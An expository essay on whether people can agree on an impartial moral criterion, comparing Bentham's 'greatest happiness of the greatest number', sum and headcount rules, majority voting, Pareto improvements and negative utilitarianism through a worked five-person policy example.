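# The best for everyone or the greatest number: whether people can agree on one impartial moral criterion

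## What an impartial moral criterion is

An impartial moral criterion is a test of whether an act or policy is right. It gives the same interest the same weight, whoever has it. Such a test is hardest to apply when interests conflict, so that helping some people means harming others. A new road shortens thousands of journeys but ruins the sleep of a few households beside it. A hospital that buys one very expensive drug has less to spend on hip operations. Someone has to choose in these cases, even if everyone agrees that both groups matter equally.

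Many people treat two familiar moral criteria as one. The first is that the right choice brings the most good and the least harm to everyone. The second is the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham's slogan, "the greatest happiness of the greatest number". The two differ, and each can be interpreted in several ways that lead to different choices.

### Criterion and procedure

A moral criterion, such as "the right policy is the one that saves the most lives," specifies what makes a policy right but leaves open how people should decide what to do. Much argument about utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if it produces the largest total of good minus bad for everyone, mistakenly treats the criterion as a method for making decisions. The classic utilitarians never asked people to work out every effect of every act on every person for all time, though critics object that nobody could. Bentham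 did not expect people to run through his calculus before each moral judgment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* recounts, and Henry Sidgwick, his Victorian successor, held that the end that makes acts right need not be the end people consciously aim at. The entry compares this with golf and investing. The laws of physics determine where a golf ball lands, but golfers don't work through the mechanics before a shot. The test of a good investment is its total return, but an investor may do best by buying an index fund and leaving it alone.

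If people ignore the criterion when they decide how to act, it is fair to ask what it is for. The usual reply is that people can use it to choose between procedures. A hospital can check whether its rules about whom to treat first save the most lives, even if no nurse asks that question at the bedside. This reply seems right, and it affects which objections count against the criterion. The complaint that nobody could live by calculating like that is an objection to a procedure, and a critic of the criterion needs a case where it picks out the wrong act.

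### Two meanings of impartiality

The philosopher Bernard Gert proposed a purely formal definition of impartiality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) takes as its starting point. A person is impartial toward a group in some respect if her actions in that respect are not influenced by which members of the group gain or lose. The same person can therefore be impartial in one way and partial in another. For example, a professor on a hiring committee may judge applicants on merit alone, and at home look after her children equally while preferring them to other people's children.

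The definition also counts some wrongful acts as impartial. A murderer who picks his victims for their resemblance to a celebrity is impartial about their jobs and religions. A parent who promises an heirloom to one son and then tosses a coin to choose between him and his brother is also impartial, but wrongs the son who was promised it. Moral impartiality must therefore require something more, and there are at least two possible accounts of what that is.

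One kind of impartiality is the unbiased application of rules. In *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*, Hooker says that applying a rule impartially means being guided only by the distinctions the rule itself draws. He imagines Ivan, who must reward people in proportion to their contribution but ranks strength above planning because he likes strong people. This makes Ivan biased even if his shares fit a reasonable interpretation of "contribution". A woman who follows the rule "when the benefits are about equal, help your own friends and family first" can apply it impartially. The rule itself may still be a bad one, and someone can even campaign for a moral code because it favors his own group and then apply it without bias.

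The other candidate is equal weight for equal interests, meaning that a benefit or harm to one person matters exactly as much as a benefit or harm of the same size to anyone else. An hour of toothache matters as much for a cleaner as for a government minister. Someone can set aside their own attachments and still fail to meet this standard. Hooker describes a person who thinks the best songwriters are the most admirable people alive and judges every moral rule mainly by what it does for them. This person writes no songs and has no songwriter friends, so he isn't favoring himself or his circle, but he still counts a benefit to a songwriter for more than the same benefit to a plumber.

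Equal weight does not require identical treatment. A court that sent every defendant to prison for a year, guilty or innocent, would treat them identically, but hardly anyone would say it treated them as equals. In a notorious example from 1793, William Godwin imagined a burning building from which a rescuer can save only one of two people, Archbishop Fénelon or a chambermaid. Godwin would save the archbishop because his books would benefit thousands of readers, and he insisted that the answer stays the same if the chambermaid is the rescuer's own mother. This reasoning counts everyone's interests equally, including the readers', but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry leaves open whether it treats the chambermaid as an equal.

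An impartial criterion need not require people to live like Godwin, which few want to do. Hooker thinks that giving everyone's welfare equal weight is a poor direct guide to how people spend their own time and money, and that rules which let parents favor their children may themselves pass an impartial test. But he thinks someone who runs the UN's food aid must give equal weight to everyone's welfare, whatever their religion, race or region, within limits such as the prohibitions on murder and fraud. Almost everyone agrees that officials should not favor some people over others, so public policy is the natural place to compare criteria.

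### From equal weight to adding

Applying rules without bias does not favour any particular moral criterion, because the outcome depends on the rules. Giving equal weight to everyone's benefits, however, seems to lead directly to adding them up. If a benefit to one person matters exactly as much as the same benefit to another, two such benefits would seem to matter twice as much as one. This reasoning helps explain why Hooker calls utilitarian concern "the most obvious form of impartial concern".

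But the claim introduced by "surely" depends on an unstated premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentialism breaks classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent. Two of them are equal consideration of similar benefits and aggregation, the claim that the value of the whole depends on the values of its parts. A person can accept equal consideration and reject aggregation. Hooker, who defends judging moral rules by their consequences, once argued that giving extra weight to benefits for the worse off is a bias in their favor, much as elitism is a bias in favor of an elite. In this essay he withdraws that objection and concedes that no appeal to impartiality can by itself settle which distinctions between people matter fundamentally.

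The same gap is the subject of Nagel, in *The Justification of Equality*, who describes three rival views that all give equal weight to each person's point of view:

- The utilitarian in effect hands each person a vote in proportion to the size of his interest, and counts the votes. What wins is a majority of interests, which need not be a majority of persons, so a few people with a great deal at stake can outvote many with little.
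- The defender of individual rights gives each person a limited veto over what others may do to him. Nobody adds the vetoes together.
- The egalitarian gives the worst off a prior claim to improvement, largely regardless of how many other people would gain more.

Nagel argues that these people agree that everyone is morally equal but disagree about what that equality consists in. If he is right, none of them can win the argument by calling their view "impartial". They have to defend the way they combine people's interests.

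### Well-being and its measurement

All of these views need some idea of what makes a person's life go better or worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines well-being as how well a person's life is going for that person. Relief from chronic pain, for example, normally raises it. Philosophers disagree about what well-being consists in, and usually sort the theories into three kinds: those based on pleasure, those based on satisfying desires, and those that list things that are good for people whether or not they want them. The criteria in dispute here can mostly work with any of the three.

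An extra hundred dollars usually does less for a rich person than for a poor one, which gives a utilitarian some reason to spread money evenly. Points of well-being already account for this difference, so a rise from 10 to 11 is the same size of benefit as a rise from 40 to 41. Someone who thinks the first rise matters more is making a further moral judgment, not correcting the measurement.

Another problem is comparing the strength of different people's preferences. Jones's choices can show which of his own preferences is stronger, but not whether he wants a thing done more than Smith wants it stopped. Philosophers have proposed many solutions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentialism reports that every one has drawn criticism. Strength of preference may also be the wrong thing to compare. Nagel quotes the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's example of a man willing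 to go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. His willingness does not give him as strong a claim to other people's help with the monument as he would have to their help with getting enough to eat.

Utilitarians share this difficulty with anyone who wants to know whether one person's loss is bigger than another's gain, since that requires such a comparison. Part of the appeal of counting how many people gain is that it does not require one.

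### Claims and aggregation

In the sense Scanlon's example relies on, a claim is a person's moral reason to be helped, and it is stronger the more that person stands to lose. A patient who will lose a leg without surgery has a stronger claim on the surgeon than one who will lose a toenail. Voorhoeve (2014) defines the term more fully in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, and Tomlin (2017) sets out that definition clause by clause in *On Limited Aggregation*. A person has a claim if and only if their well-being is at stake. Claims compete when nobody can satisfy them all. A claim is stronger the more the help would raise the person's well-being, and also the lower their well-being would be without it. The clause about the starting level is a separate moral commitment, since it favors people who are badly off, and a strict utilitarian would reject it.

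Aggregation means combining the benefits and harms of different people so that many small ones can outweigh a large one. On a fully aggregative view, some number of mild headaches is worse than one death. Tomlin illustrates the disagreement with two rescues. In both, you can save either one person from death or a larger group from a lesser harm, which is paralysis in the first case and a mild headache in the second. Someone who always aggregates needs to know the size of the group before choosing in either case. Someone who never aggregates saves the one person from death in both, however large the group. Many people would let enough cases of paralysis outweigh a death, but not any number of headaches.

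Tomlin cautions that cases of this sort concern whom to rescue. Someone who believes that enough headaches outweigh a life in a rescue can still hold that it would be wrong to kill a person to cure the headaches.

### Five people and three policies

Five people, A to E, all start at a well-being of 20. A government can adopt one of three policies. The effects are certain, and nobody else gains or loses anything.

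| Policy | A | B | C | D | E | People who gain | People who lose | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | −10 | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| Y | +20 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 4 | +16 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | +3 | +3 | 2 | 0 | +6 |

Policy X has the most gainers, four out of five. Policy Y has the largest net total, +16, because A gains 20 and the other four people lose 1 each. The net total is −2 for X and +6 for Z. Z is the only policy with no losers.

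Each of these grounds for choosing is impartial, at least in the sense that it does not depend on people's names. If A and E trade places in every row, X still has four gainers, Y still totals +16, and Z still leaves nobody worse off. So people who choose X for its number of gainers, Y for its total, or Z because it harms no one can all truthfully say that they were impartial in this sense.

The table is deliberately simple. Everyone starts at the same level, and the table doesn't show how the losses come about. A defender of rights would want to know whether E loses 10 points under X because the government takes away something E has a right to or because it stops paying for something E merely enjoyed, but the numbers are the same in both cases.

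The example raises three questions: which policy each familiar formula favors once it is defined exactly, which formula has the best arguments behind it, and whether people who disagree about that could still settle on one. Philosophers disagree about the last question. Hooker hopes that impartial, rational and well-informed people would converge on the same moral rules, while Gert, by Hooker's account, doubts it for many areas of morality. Whether they would converge depends heavily on what "impartial" means, because an admirer of sports stars who is as disinterested as the admirer of songwriters would almost certainly rank the rules differently. Others have tried to force convergence by asking what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which of the five they will be.

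## The greatest happiness of the greatest number

Bentham made this phrase famous but did not coin it. In 1700 Leibniz wrote of obtaining the most good "for the greatest multitude possible" (translation quoted in Gustafsson 2018, *Bentham's Binary Form of Maximizing Utilitarianism*). In 1725 the philosopher Francis Hutcheson published a version in which the "dignity" of some people could make up for the larger number of others, which falls well short of giving equal interests equal weight. Postema (1998), in *Bentham's Equality-Sensitive Utilitarianism*, thinks this alone would have given Bentham a strong reason to insist that each person counts for one. But Bentham apparently didn't know Hutcheson's version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015).

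Bentham's most likely source was the Italian law reformer Cesare Beccaria, who wrote in 1764 of the greatest happiness "divisa nel maggior numero" ("divided among the greater number"). The English translation of 1768 dropped the idea of dividing and made the phrase "the greatest happiness of the greatest number". Burns (2005), in *Happiness and Utility*, thinks Bentham probably read that translation in 1769. Bentham sometimes wrongly recalled finding the phrase in an essay by Joseph Priestley. In a recollection printed in *Deontology, or the Science of Morality*, he praised the phrase for tying happiness to "the majority, with the many".

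In 1776 Bentham called it a "fundamental axiom" that the greatest happiness of the greatest number is "the measure of right and wrong". Then he almost stopped using the phrase. It appears nowhere in his best-known book, *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, which he had mostly written by 1780. The historian Robert Shackleton could not find it in anything else Bentham published for over forty years. Bentham wrote of the "principle of utility" instead, but later regretted the term because "utility" did not make people think of pleasure and pain.

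The philosopher David Lyons suggested in 1973 that the phrase vanished because it implied concern for everyone, while Bentham's principle at the time covered only the people whose conduct he wanted to direct. Burns doubts this, since Bentham later used the phrase both for the members of a single state and when declaring good will to all mankind. Burns links the phrase's return to Bentham's politics, since Bentham became a committed democrat in the years after 1808, was using the phrase in manuscripts by 1811, and used it constantly in print from 1820. Bentham thought that in every country except the United States a "ruling few" pursued their own happiness at the expense of the "subject many", and the phrase made a good slogan against them.

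In that fight it hardly mattered whether "the greatest number" meant the majority or everyone, because when the minority is a handful of rulers, a policy that is good for the majority will usually be good for the population as a whole. The distinction matters more when the minority is nearly half the country.

### "All" and "the greatest number"

Bentham compared the two formulas in 1822, in manuscripts for his *Constitutional Code*. At first he treated them as the same. In an extract from these papers now titled *The Greatest Happiness of the Greatest Number*, he defined the proper end of government as the greatest happiness of all the members of the community, "in other words, the greatest happiness of the greatest number".

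A few pages later he distinguished them. He wrote that "the greatest happiness of all" would do if one person's happiness could increase without limit and never reduce anyone else's. But any person's happiness can conflict with any other's. He imagined two people in a house for a month without enough food to keep both alive. Since cases like this arise, he concluded that a formula fit "for all occasions" must refer to the greatest number.

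The example shows why "all" fails, but "the greatest number" doesn't settle it either, because only one of the two people can live, whoever gets the food. The new formula helps only when the competing groups differ in size. In those cases, Bentham called it a "sinister" end of government to put the happiness of any smaller number above that of the greatest number. Taken literally, this condemns policy Y from the five-person example, which benefits A at the expense of the other four.

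### Why Bentham dropped "the greatest number"

In the summer of 1829 Bentham drafted an essay for the *Westminster Review* in which he rejected the words "of the greatest number" in his own slogan. He wrote that some years earlier he had found an "altogether incontestable" reason for "discarding this appendage". Rosen (2003), in *Classical Utilitarianism from Hume to Mill*, quotes the figures he used. In Bentham's example, 4,001 people each have an equal portion of happiness. If the portions of 2,000 of them are taken away and divided among the other 2,001, the majority is better off, but Bentham held that the community has lost happiness overall.

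To reach that result, Bentham needed a reason to think that the losers lose more than the winners gain. If happiness could pass from person to person without loss, the total would still be 4,001 portions, and each member of the majority would have almost two. He wrote that the human "receptacle" can hold more unhappiness than happiness in a given time. Rosen finds this remark unclear, and Postema thinks Bentham was being ironic about people who treat others as mere receptacles.

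His next version is easier to follow because it concerns the means of happiness. The 4,001 people start with equal money, power and liberty. Someone enslaves 2,000 of them and divides them and their property among the other 2,001. Bentham asked whether this would increase the happiness of the whole number, and answered, "The question answers itself." The masters each gain about one slave and nearly double their property, while each slave loses nearly everything. This fits two of his general views, that losing something usually hurts more than gaining it pleases, and that each addition to a person's wealth adds less happiness than the one before.

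He applied the argument to the Catholics of Great Britain and the Protestants of Ireland. Both were minorities, and he thought the "greatest number" principle could justify the majority in enslaving them.

The principle has an even stranger consequence if a government applies it more than once. The 2,001 winners can divide again, so that 1,001 of them take everything from the other 1,000. The original 2,000 losers have nothing left to lose, so at every step more people gain than lose, and after twelve steps two people own everything. Bentham made a similar point about sacrificing one person's fortune to increase other people's. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes him, however many people you have sacrificed, "you will always have the same reason to add one more".

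Bentham objected to the majority principle because it reduces total happiness. That objection would not apply to a form of slavery that increased the total. He thought no form of slavery did, but someone who believes slavery would be wrong even then needs a different argument.

### Gainers, votes and totals

Policy X resembles Bentham's example on a small scale. It produces a gain of 8 points if the government ignores E, who loses 10, and a net loss of 2 if the government counts E.

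Three ways of choosing are easy to confuse here:

- The headcount rule is to choose the option that makes the largest number of people better off. X wins.
- Majority vote is to choose the option that more people prefer to each rival. If all five people vote for what is best for themselves, X wins again.
- The sum rule is to choose the option with the largest total of well-being, gains minus losses. Y wins, and X comes last.

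The votes go as follows:

| Contest | Votes for the winner | Votes for the loser |
|---|---|---|
| X beats Y, 3 to 2 | B, C, D | A, E |
| X beats Z, 3 to 2 | A, B, C | D, E |
| Z beats Y, 4 to 1 | B, C, D, E | A |

So the policy with the most gainers also beats both rivals in a vote, yet it is the only one of the three that makes the group worse off in total. If E lost 1,000 points instead of 10, the number of gainers and the votes would stay the same. The same problem affects any procedure that counts votes but ignores how much each person stands to gain or lose, including some ways of training AI systems on many people's judgments.

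Nagel's version of utilitarianism gives each person a vote proportional to the size of his interest, which reverses the result between X and Y. A has 18 points at stake and E has 9, so Y gets 27 votes. B, C and D have 3 points each at stake, so X gets 9. The margin of 18 equals the difference in total points between X and Y.

The headcount rule and majority vote give the same result for X, but they can differ. Suppose a fourth policy, W, gives every person 1 point. W has five gainers and X has four, so W wins under the headcount rule. But in a vote, A to D would choose X, because 2 points are better than 1, and X would win by 4 to 1. The results differ because the headcount rule counts who gains relative to how things stand now, while voters compare the policies with each other. The headcount result can therefore change if people disagree about the starting point.

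Another defect of majority vote as a moral criterion is that it may fail to pick a winner. Suppose three people would get 3, 1 and 2 points from policy P; 2, 3 and 1 from policy Q; and 1, 2 and 3 from policy R. P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P, each by two votes to one. Whichever policy the group adopts, a majority would prefer another. The three policies tie under both the headcount rule and the sum rule, because each benefits all three people and gives them 6 points in total.

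### Maximizing two things at once

The economist Francis Edgeworth objected in 1881 that Bentham's slogan contradicts itself, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made the same objection in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). A principle cannot require people to maximize two quantities at once, because the option with the most of one may not have the most of the other. In the five-person example, no policy has both the most gainers and the greatest happiness.

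Von Neumann and Morgenstern allowed that someone could repair the slogan by ranking its two aims or taking a weighted average of them. This removes the contradiction, but the two possible rankings give opposite answers. X is the right choice if the number of gainers comes first and total happiness only breaks ties, and Y is the right choice if the order is reversed.

A weighted average leaves the same choice open in the form of a number. Let each gainer be worth *k* extra points on top of the total change in well-being:

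- X scores −2 + 4*k*
- Y scores 16 + *k*
- Z scores 6 + 2*k*

X overtakes Y when *k* is greater than 6. Z never comes first, because it beats Y only when *k* is above 10 and beats X only when *k* is below 4. Someone who uses this version has to explain, without help from the slogan, why making one more person better off should be worth six points of well-being, or two, or none.

Gustafsson thinks the charge misreads the slogan. He takes "the greatest number" to specify whose happiness goes into the sum, namely that of as many people as possible, which means everybody. Earlier moralists had often counted only the happiness of the agent or of a ruling class. On this reading, the slogan requires people to maximize one thing, the total happiness of all. He compares it with maximin, the rule of making the worst outcome as good as possible, which involves both a maximum and a minimum without contradiction.

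This reading is coherent and fits Leibniz's sentence well, but it fits Bentham's 1822 manuscript badly. There Bentham replaced "all" with "the greatest number" for cases where people's happiness conflicts, which he had no reason to do if both expressions meant everybody. The reading does capture what he wanted by the end of the decade. In his essay "On Retrenchment" he imagined two communities, of 1,001 and 1,000 people, and pointed out that the larger could live in the greatest comfort and the smaller in the greatest torment without violating the "greatest number" formula. He preferred the arrangement that produced the greatest happiness "of all together".

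### Equal shares or the largest total

Bentham used the phrase again in 1831, two years after discarding it, in a model declaration he published for parliamentary candidates. He wrote that the end of government is the greatest happiness of all the members of the community, so far as possible. It becomes the greatest happiness of the greatest number whenever it is impossible to provide "an equal quantity of happiness for every one of them". He explained that this happens when the government must sacrifice part of the happiness of a few "to the greater happiness of the rest". A nearly identical sentence in his *Constitutional Code* does not mention an equal quantity.

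Three interpretations of Bentham's principle compete here:

- Postema, as Gustafsson reports him, takes the declaration to mean that a government should aim at equal happiness, and should pursue the greatest happiness only where equality is out of reach.
- Rosen thinks that for Bentham to "maximize" happiness was to extend it to as many people as possible, in equal or nearly equal shares. "The greatest number" was a fallback for cases where not everyone could have an equal share.
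- Gustafsson thinks Bentham wanted the largest total. On his reading, equal happiness is "impossible" only in the sense that a government cannot have it and the greatest happiness too, and in such a case equality gives way.

Rosen's evidence includes some verses that Bentham wrote in about 1780 to help readers remember his theory. They advise anyone pursuing a public end to let pleasures extend widely and pains "extend to few". Rosen also points to Bentham's demand that governments "maximize" the aptitude of officials. He thinks this must mean that every official should be fit for his post, because demanding the largest possible total of aptitude would make no sense. Postema shares Rosen's general view but finds some of these examples strained, and replies that a government might sensibly accept less aptitude in one office to get more in another. *Rosen's Sacrifice of Utility* (1998), a short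 reply to an earlier article by Rosen, rejects his arguments about distribution as a reading of Bentham.

An older dispute concerned the same point. The philosopher Hastings Rashdall imagined a government that could give a hundred people equal happiness, or give twenty-five of them four times as much and the rest none. The total is the same either way, so the greatest happiness principle cannot decide between the two options. Rashdall thought Bentham had seen this problem and had offered "everyone to count for one" as a separate rule for distributing happiness. *A Note about Bentham on Equality and about the Greatest Happiness Principle* (1973) argues against Rashdall that Bentham cared about the distribution of happiness only where it affected the total.

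Gustafsson has the better case. The declaration of 1831 ends by allowing the government to sacrifice some of the happiness of a few people for the greater happiness of the rest, which is hard to explain if equality comes first. Elsewhere, Bentham defined happiness as the sum of pleasures, sometimes subtracting pains, and his method for judging an act was to total its effects on each person and then add those totals together.

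The egalitarian readers are right that Bentham usually expected equality and the largest total to go together. He wrote that the further people's shares are from equality, the smaller the sum of happiness those shares produce. This is plausible for shares of money, but it does not apply to the five-person example, where the figures already measure well-being. Y leaves A with 40 points and everyone else with 19 each, while Z leaves three people with 20 each and two with 23 each. If Gustafsson is right, Bentham's principle favors Y, while a principle that put equal shares first would favor Z.

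### When the number of people can change

So far, the same five people exist whichever policy the government adopts. Maximizing total well-being therefore leads to the same choice as maximizing average well-being, since dividing every total by five leaves the ranking unchanged. The two choices can differ when a policy affects how many people will exist.

Suppose policy V leaves A to E at 20 points each and leads to the birth of a sixth person, F, whose well-being is 10. V has a higher total than Z (110 versus 106) but a lower average (about 18.3 versus 21.2), so which policy is better depends on whether the total or the average matters. The headcount rule gives no clear answer, because philosophers disagree about whether F is better off than if he had never existed.

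Peter Singer claimed in 1976 that Bentham had missed the distinction between totals and averages. Gustafsson disagrees, because Bentham carefully distinguished a country's wealth from its "opulence", its wealth relative to its population. In one passage Bentham argues that a community of 10,000 people with some extra wealth should share it among themselves instead of using it to support additional people. His reason was survival rather than the average. He thought that people living at bare subsistence could die after the first accident, while a richer community would have a reserve to keep its members alive. If he had cared about the average, he could have objected to the poor newcomers even if all of them survived.

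## What "the best good and least harm for everyone" could mean

Replacing Bentham's slogan with "the most good and the least harm for everyone" still leaves two goals, which was Edgeworth's complaint about the slogan. In the five-person example, Y does the most good, with total gains of 20 points, against 8 for X and 6 for Z. Z does the least harm, because nobody loses anything, while losses total 4 points under Y and 10 under X. To choose between Y and Z, a government must decide how much good outweighs a given amount of harm, or which of the two comes first.

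People paired benefit and harm in this way long before Bentham. The Mohists, followers of the Chinese thinker Mozi in the fifth to third centuries BCE, held that benevolent people should "promote the benefit of the world and eliminate harm to the world", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mohism* translates it. They also advocated "inclusive care", which meant having as much concern for other people's families and states as for one's own. By benefit they meant wealth, a large population and social order, and they did not claim that their standard would settle every trade-off among these. They mostly applied it to general practices such as lavish funerals and wars of conquest, which they thought did harm and brought no benefit. In such cases, promoting benefit and eliminating harm called for the same choice, so the Mohists had little need to rank them.

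### Benefit everyone and harm no one

Taken literally, the formula requires a choice that is good for each person. Economists use a slightly weaker idea, the Pareto improvement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. It is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. Z is a Pareto improvement on the present, since D and E gain and the other three stay as they are. X and Y are not, because each makes at least one person worse off.

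The test cannot rank the three policies against each other, because every switch between them makes someone worse off:

| Switch | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| From X to Y | A 18, E 9 | B, C and D 3 each |
| From X to Z | E 13, D 1 | A, B and C 2 each |
| From Z to Y | A 20 | D and E 4 each, B and C 1 each |

Reversing a switch turns the gainers into losers.

Pareto improvements are easy to accept because nobody loses, so the government doesn't have to compare one person's loss with another's gain. But some people may still object to how the gains are divided. If a policy gave A 20 points and left everyone else unchanged, B could reasonably ask why A got the whole gain.

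The bigger weakness is that large groups can rarely make a Pareto improvement. Suppose a policy has a 1 percent chance of harming each person, independently of the others. In a group of five, the chance that it harms nobody is about 95 percent. In a town of 1,000, it is about 1 in 23,000. Most taxes, roads and hospital budgets affect far more than 1,000 people.

The test gives no ranking when a policy has losers, so it does not condemn the policy. But if a government refuses to act unless nobody loses, anyone who would lose from a change can veto it, and the existing arrangement stays in place however bad it is. Freeing the slaves in Bentham's example would not be a Pareto improvement, because the masters would lose. In the five-person example, such a government could likewise never switch from whichever of X, Y and Z it adopted first.

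Compensation sometimes solves this. Under Y, A could give 1 point each to B and C and 4 points each to D and E. A would still gain 10, B and C would break even, and D and E would gain 3 each, so the result is better than Z for A and no worse for anybody else. This works if A's gain is money or something else that A can hand over without waste, but not if it is a cure for A's illness. The other four have still lost until A compensates them.

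In *Protecting individual identity and diversity in a united world*, Ron House (2005) proposes a moral principle close to this reading. Goodness, he writes, is the attempt to benefit everyone, and evil is the attempt to harm "even a single innocent one". He admits that benefiting everyone and harming no one is usually impossible. Utilitarians respond by requiring only that people do as much good on balance as they can. House keeps the full aim but judges people by what they attempt, whatever the outcome. If a criminal threatens to kill ten people unless you kill one, House thinks you must refuse, because killing the one would be an attempt to harm an innocent person. He thinks you should then try to save the ten, perhaps by calling the police, even if you feel sure it won't work.

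The principle is less helpful when every option leads to someone's death. House imagines a lever connected to a computer. One setting kills one person now, the other kills ten people later, and nothing else is possible. He thinks neither choice is evil, because the person at the lever does not intend to kill anyone, and neither is good, because each treats somebody's benefit as less important than somebody else's. House expects that in practice a follower of his principle would choose the later deaths, to gain time to sabotage the computer. But if sabotage could work, the two settings were not the only possibilities. If it could not, the delay would achieve nothing and nine more people would die.

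A government choosing between X and Y is more like the person at the lever than the person facing the criminal. House applies his principle to laws, and argues that patent law is wrong because its fees, often tens of thousands of dollars, shut out poor inventors. The complaint is fair, but his cheaper system would presumably cost some existing patent holders money, and the aim of benefiting everyone is no guide to which losses a legislator should accept.

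### Counting harms for more than benefits

A more flexible reading permits losses but gives them extra weight. Let each point that someone loses count *k* times as much as a point that someone gains. The three policies then score as follows:

| | Score | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3.5 | *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 − 10*k* | −2 | −12 | −27 | −42 |
| Y | 20 − 4*k* | 16 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
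| Z | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

When *k* is 1, this is the sum rule. Y wins when *k* is below 3.5, Z wins when it is above 3.5, and they tie at 3.5. X never wins, even if losses count for nothing. When *k* is above 5, Y scores worse than leaving things as they are. So a person who thinks harm matters more than benefit still has to decide whether *k* is above or below 3.5 to choose between Y and Z.

The psychology of loss doesn't justify giving losses extra weight. Bentham was probably right that losses usually hurt more than gains please, but the points already include this, so multiplying a loss again would count the same fact twice. Concern for people who are badly off is also different from giving losses extra weight. Someone who rejects X because it leaves E with only 10 points may be giving priority to the worst off. If so, they would feel differently about the same loss to a person with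 200 points.

Toby Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* raises a harder problem about giving extra weight to suffering. To say that suffering counts *k* times as much as happiness, you need units that measure both, and Ord can think of only two candidates. One is how morally good or bad an experience is, but on that scale a unit of suffering and a unit of happiness matter equally by definition, so *k* is 1. The other is how much the experience adds to or takes from a person's well-being. *k* makes sense with that unit, but it leads to an odd result. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to get 10 units of happiness. Each person would be better off by 5. But if *k* is 3, the trade scores 10 − 15, or −5, so a rule meant to protect people from harm would require them to prevent a trade that benefits everyone.

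This objection works against rules that weigh the good and bad parts of a single life separately. The scores for X, Y and Z avoid it because they use each person's overall gain or loss and multiply only the losses by *k*. Everyone in Ord's example gains 5 points overall, so *k* does not apply.

But the method also has an odd result, because it can reject two policies separately and accept them together. Suppose one policy gives A 5 points and costs B 2, and another gives B 5 points and costs A 2. With *k* at 3, each scores 5 − 6, or −1, so the government should reject both. Together, they give A and B 3 points each and harm nobody, so the government should accept the package. The verdict therefore depends on whether ministers put the policies in one bill or two. The sum rule has no such problem, since each policy scores 3 and the pair scores 6.

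None of this proves that *k* must be 1. Someone could reasonably think that a government has a stronger duty to protect what people already have than to help them get more. But that view is about what people are entitled to keep, and the size of their losses cannot establish it.

### Preventing suffering first

The last reading puts reducing harm first and uses benefit only to break ties, if at all. Its best-known source is the philosopher Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, first published in 1945. Popper wanted to replace "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". He thought that suffering is a direct appeal for help, and that there is no similar appeal to make a contented man happier. He also thought one person's pleasure could not outweigh another's pain. He cared about how suffering is distributed as well as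 its total, and in a passage reproduced by the quotation site Quotewise, he added that people should share unavoidable suffering, such as hunger in a famine, as equally as possible.

Popper also had a political reason, which was that a ruler who claims to know what will make people happy can use that claim as an excuse for a benevolent dictatorship. NPTEL's *Economic and utilitarian theories*, an Indian course text, quotes him as wanting governments to fight avoidable misery and leave increasing happiness mainly to private initiative.

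In *Negative Utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart (1958) named the view and gave the objection that most people still cite. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. Some people will certainly suffer if humanity survives, so on this view the ruler has a duty to use the weapon. Almost everyone would think this wicked. Smart pointed out that an ordinary utilitarian can object that the weapon would also destroy a great deal of happiness, but someone who counts only suffering can't. He argued that the same reasoning applies to single murders, because the toothache and illness ahead of a man will usually outweigh "the brief misery of the stiletto in his back".

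Ord reports that Popper agreed the conclusion would follow if "minimize suffering" were a criterion of right action, but said he had never meant it as one. He meant it as a rule of thumb for public policy, alongside two others, that people should tolerate the tolerant and resist tyranny. This reply defends Popper's own position, but it doesn't solve the problem for anyone who wants to use "least harm" as a criterion.

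Another reply is that other criteria face objections at least as serious. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) compares the sum rule with a negative rule, on which an act is right if and only if no available alternative leads to a smaller sum of negative well-being. He then imagines that someone could kill everybody and replace them with happier beings. In the five-person example, a government might be able to painlessly kill A to E and replace them with five new people at 24 points each. The total would be 120, higher than even Y's 116, so the sum rule favors the killing. Knutsson thinks this is at least as bad as the result Smart described, because killing to prevent something terrible is generally easier to defend than killing to create more happiness.

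Knutsson is right that a supporter of the sum rule cannot use Smart's case as if their own view faced no similar objection. His comparison with more defensible killings is weaker. His examples include putting down an injured animal, which spares it great pain, and shooting someone who is about to commit murder, which stops a threat. But his own list of objections to the negative rule includes a paradise where the only remaining suffering is mild and brief. The negative rule would make it right to kill everyone there, even though this would neither spare anyone great pain nor stop a threat.

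Defenders can also argue that such killing would almost never reduce suffering in practice. Knutsson mentions that without humans there might be more wild animals living miserable lives, and that beings capable of suffering could evolve again. He finds considerations on both sides and does not claim to settle the matter. A related defense is that good people should train themselves never to consider mass killing, but Knutsson acknowledges that this does not remove the objection. It changes how people decide, but the criterion still makes the killing right whenever it would leave the least suffering.

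Others keep the focus on suffering but give happiness some role. Ord distinguishes four versions:

- Absolute: only suffering counts.
- Lexical: happiness counts, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering, however slight.
- Lexical threshold: happiness can outweigh minor suffering, but beyond some point no amount of happiness is enough.
- Weak: enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, but suffering counts for more.

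Under the absolute version, it doesn't matter whether a joyful world without suffering loses nearly all its joy. The lexical version avoids that but fails because it would justify giving up almost everything good in that world to keep one person from pricking a thumb on a rose thorn. Only the weak version needs a value for *k*.

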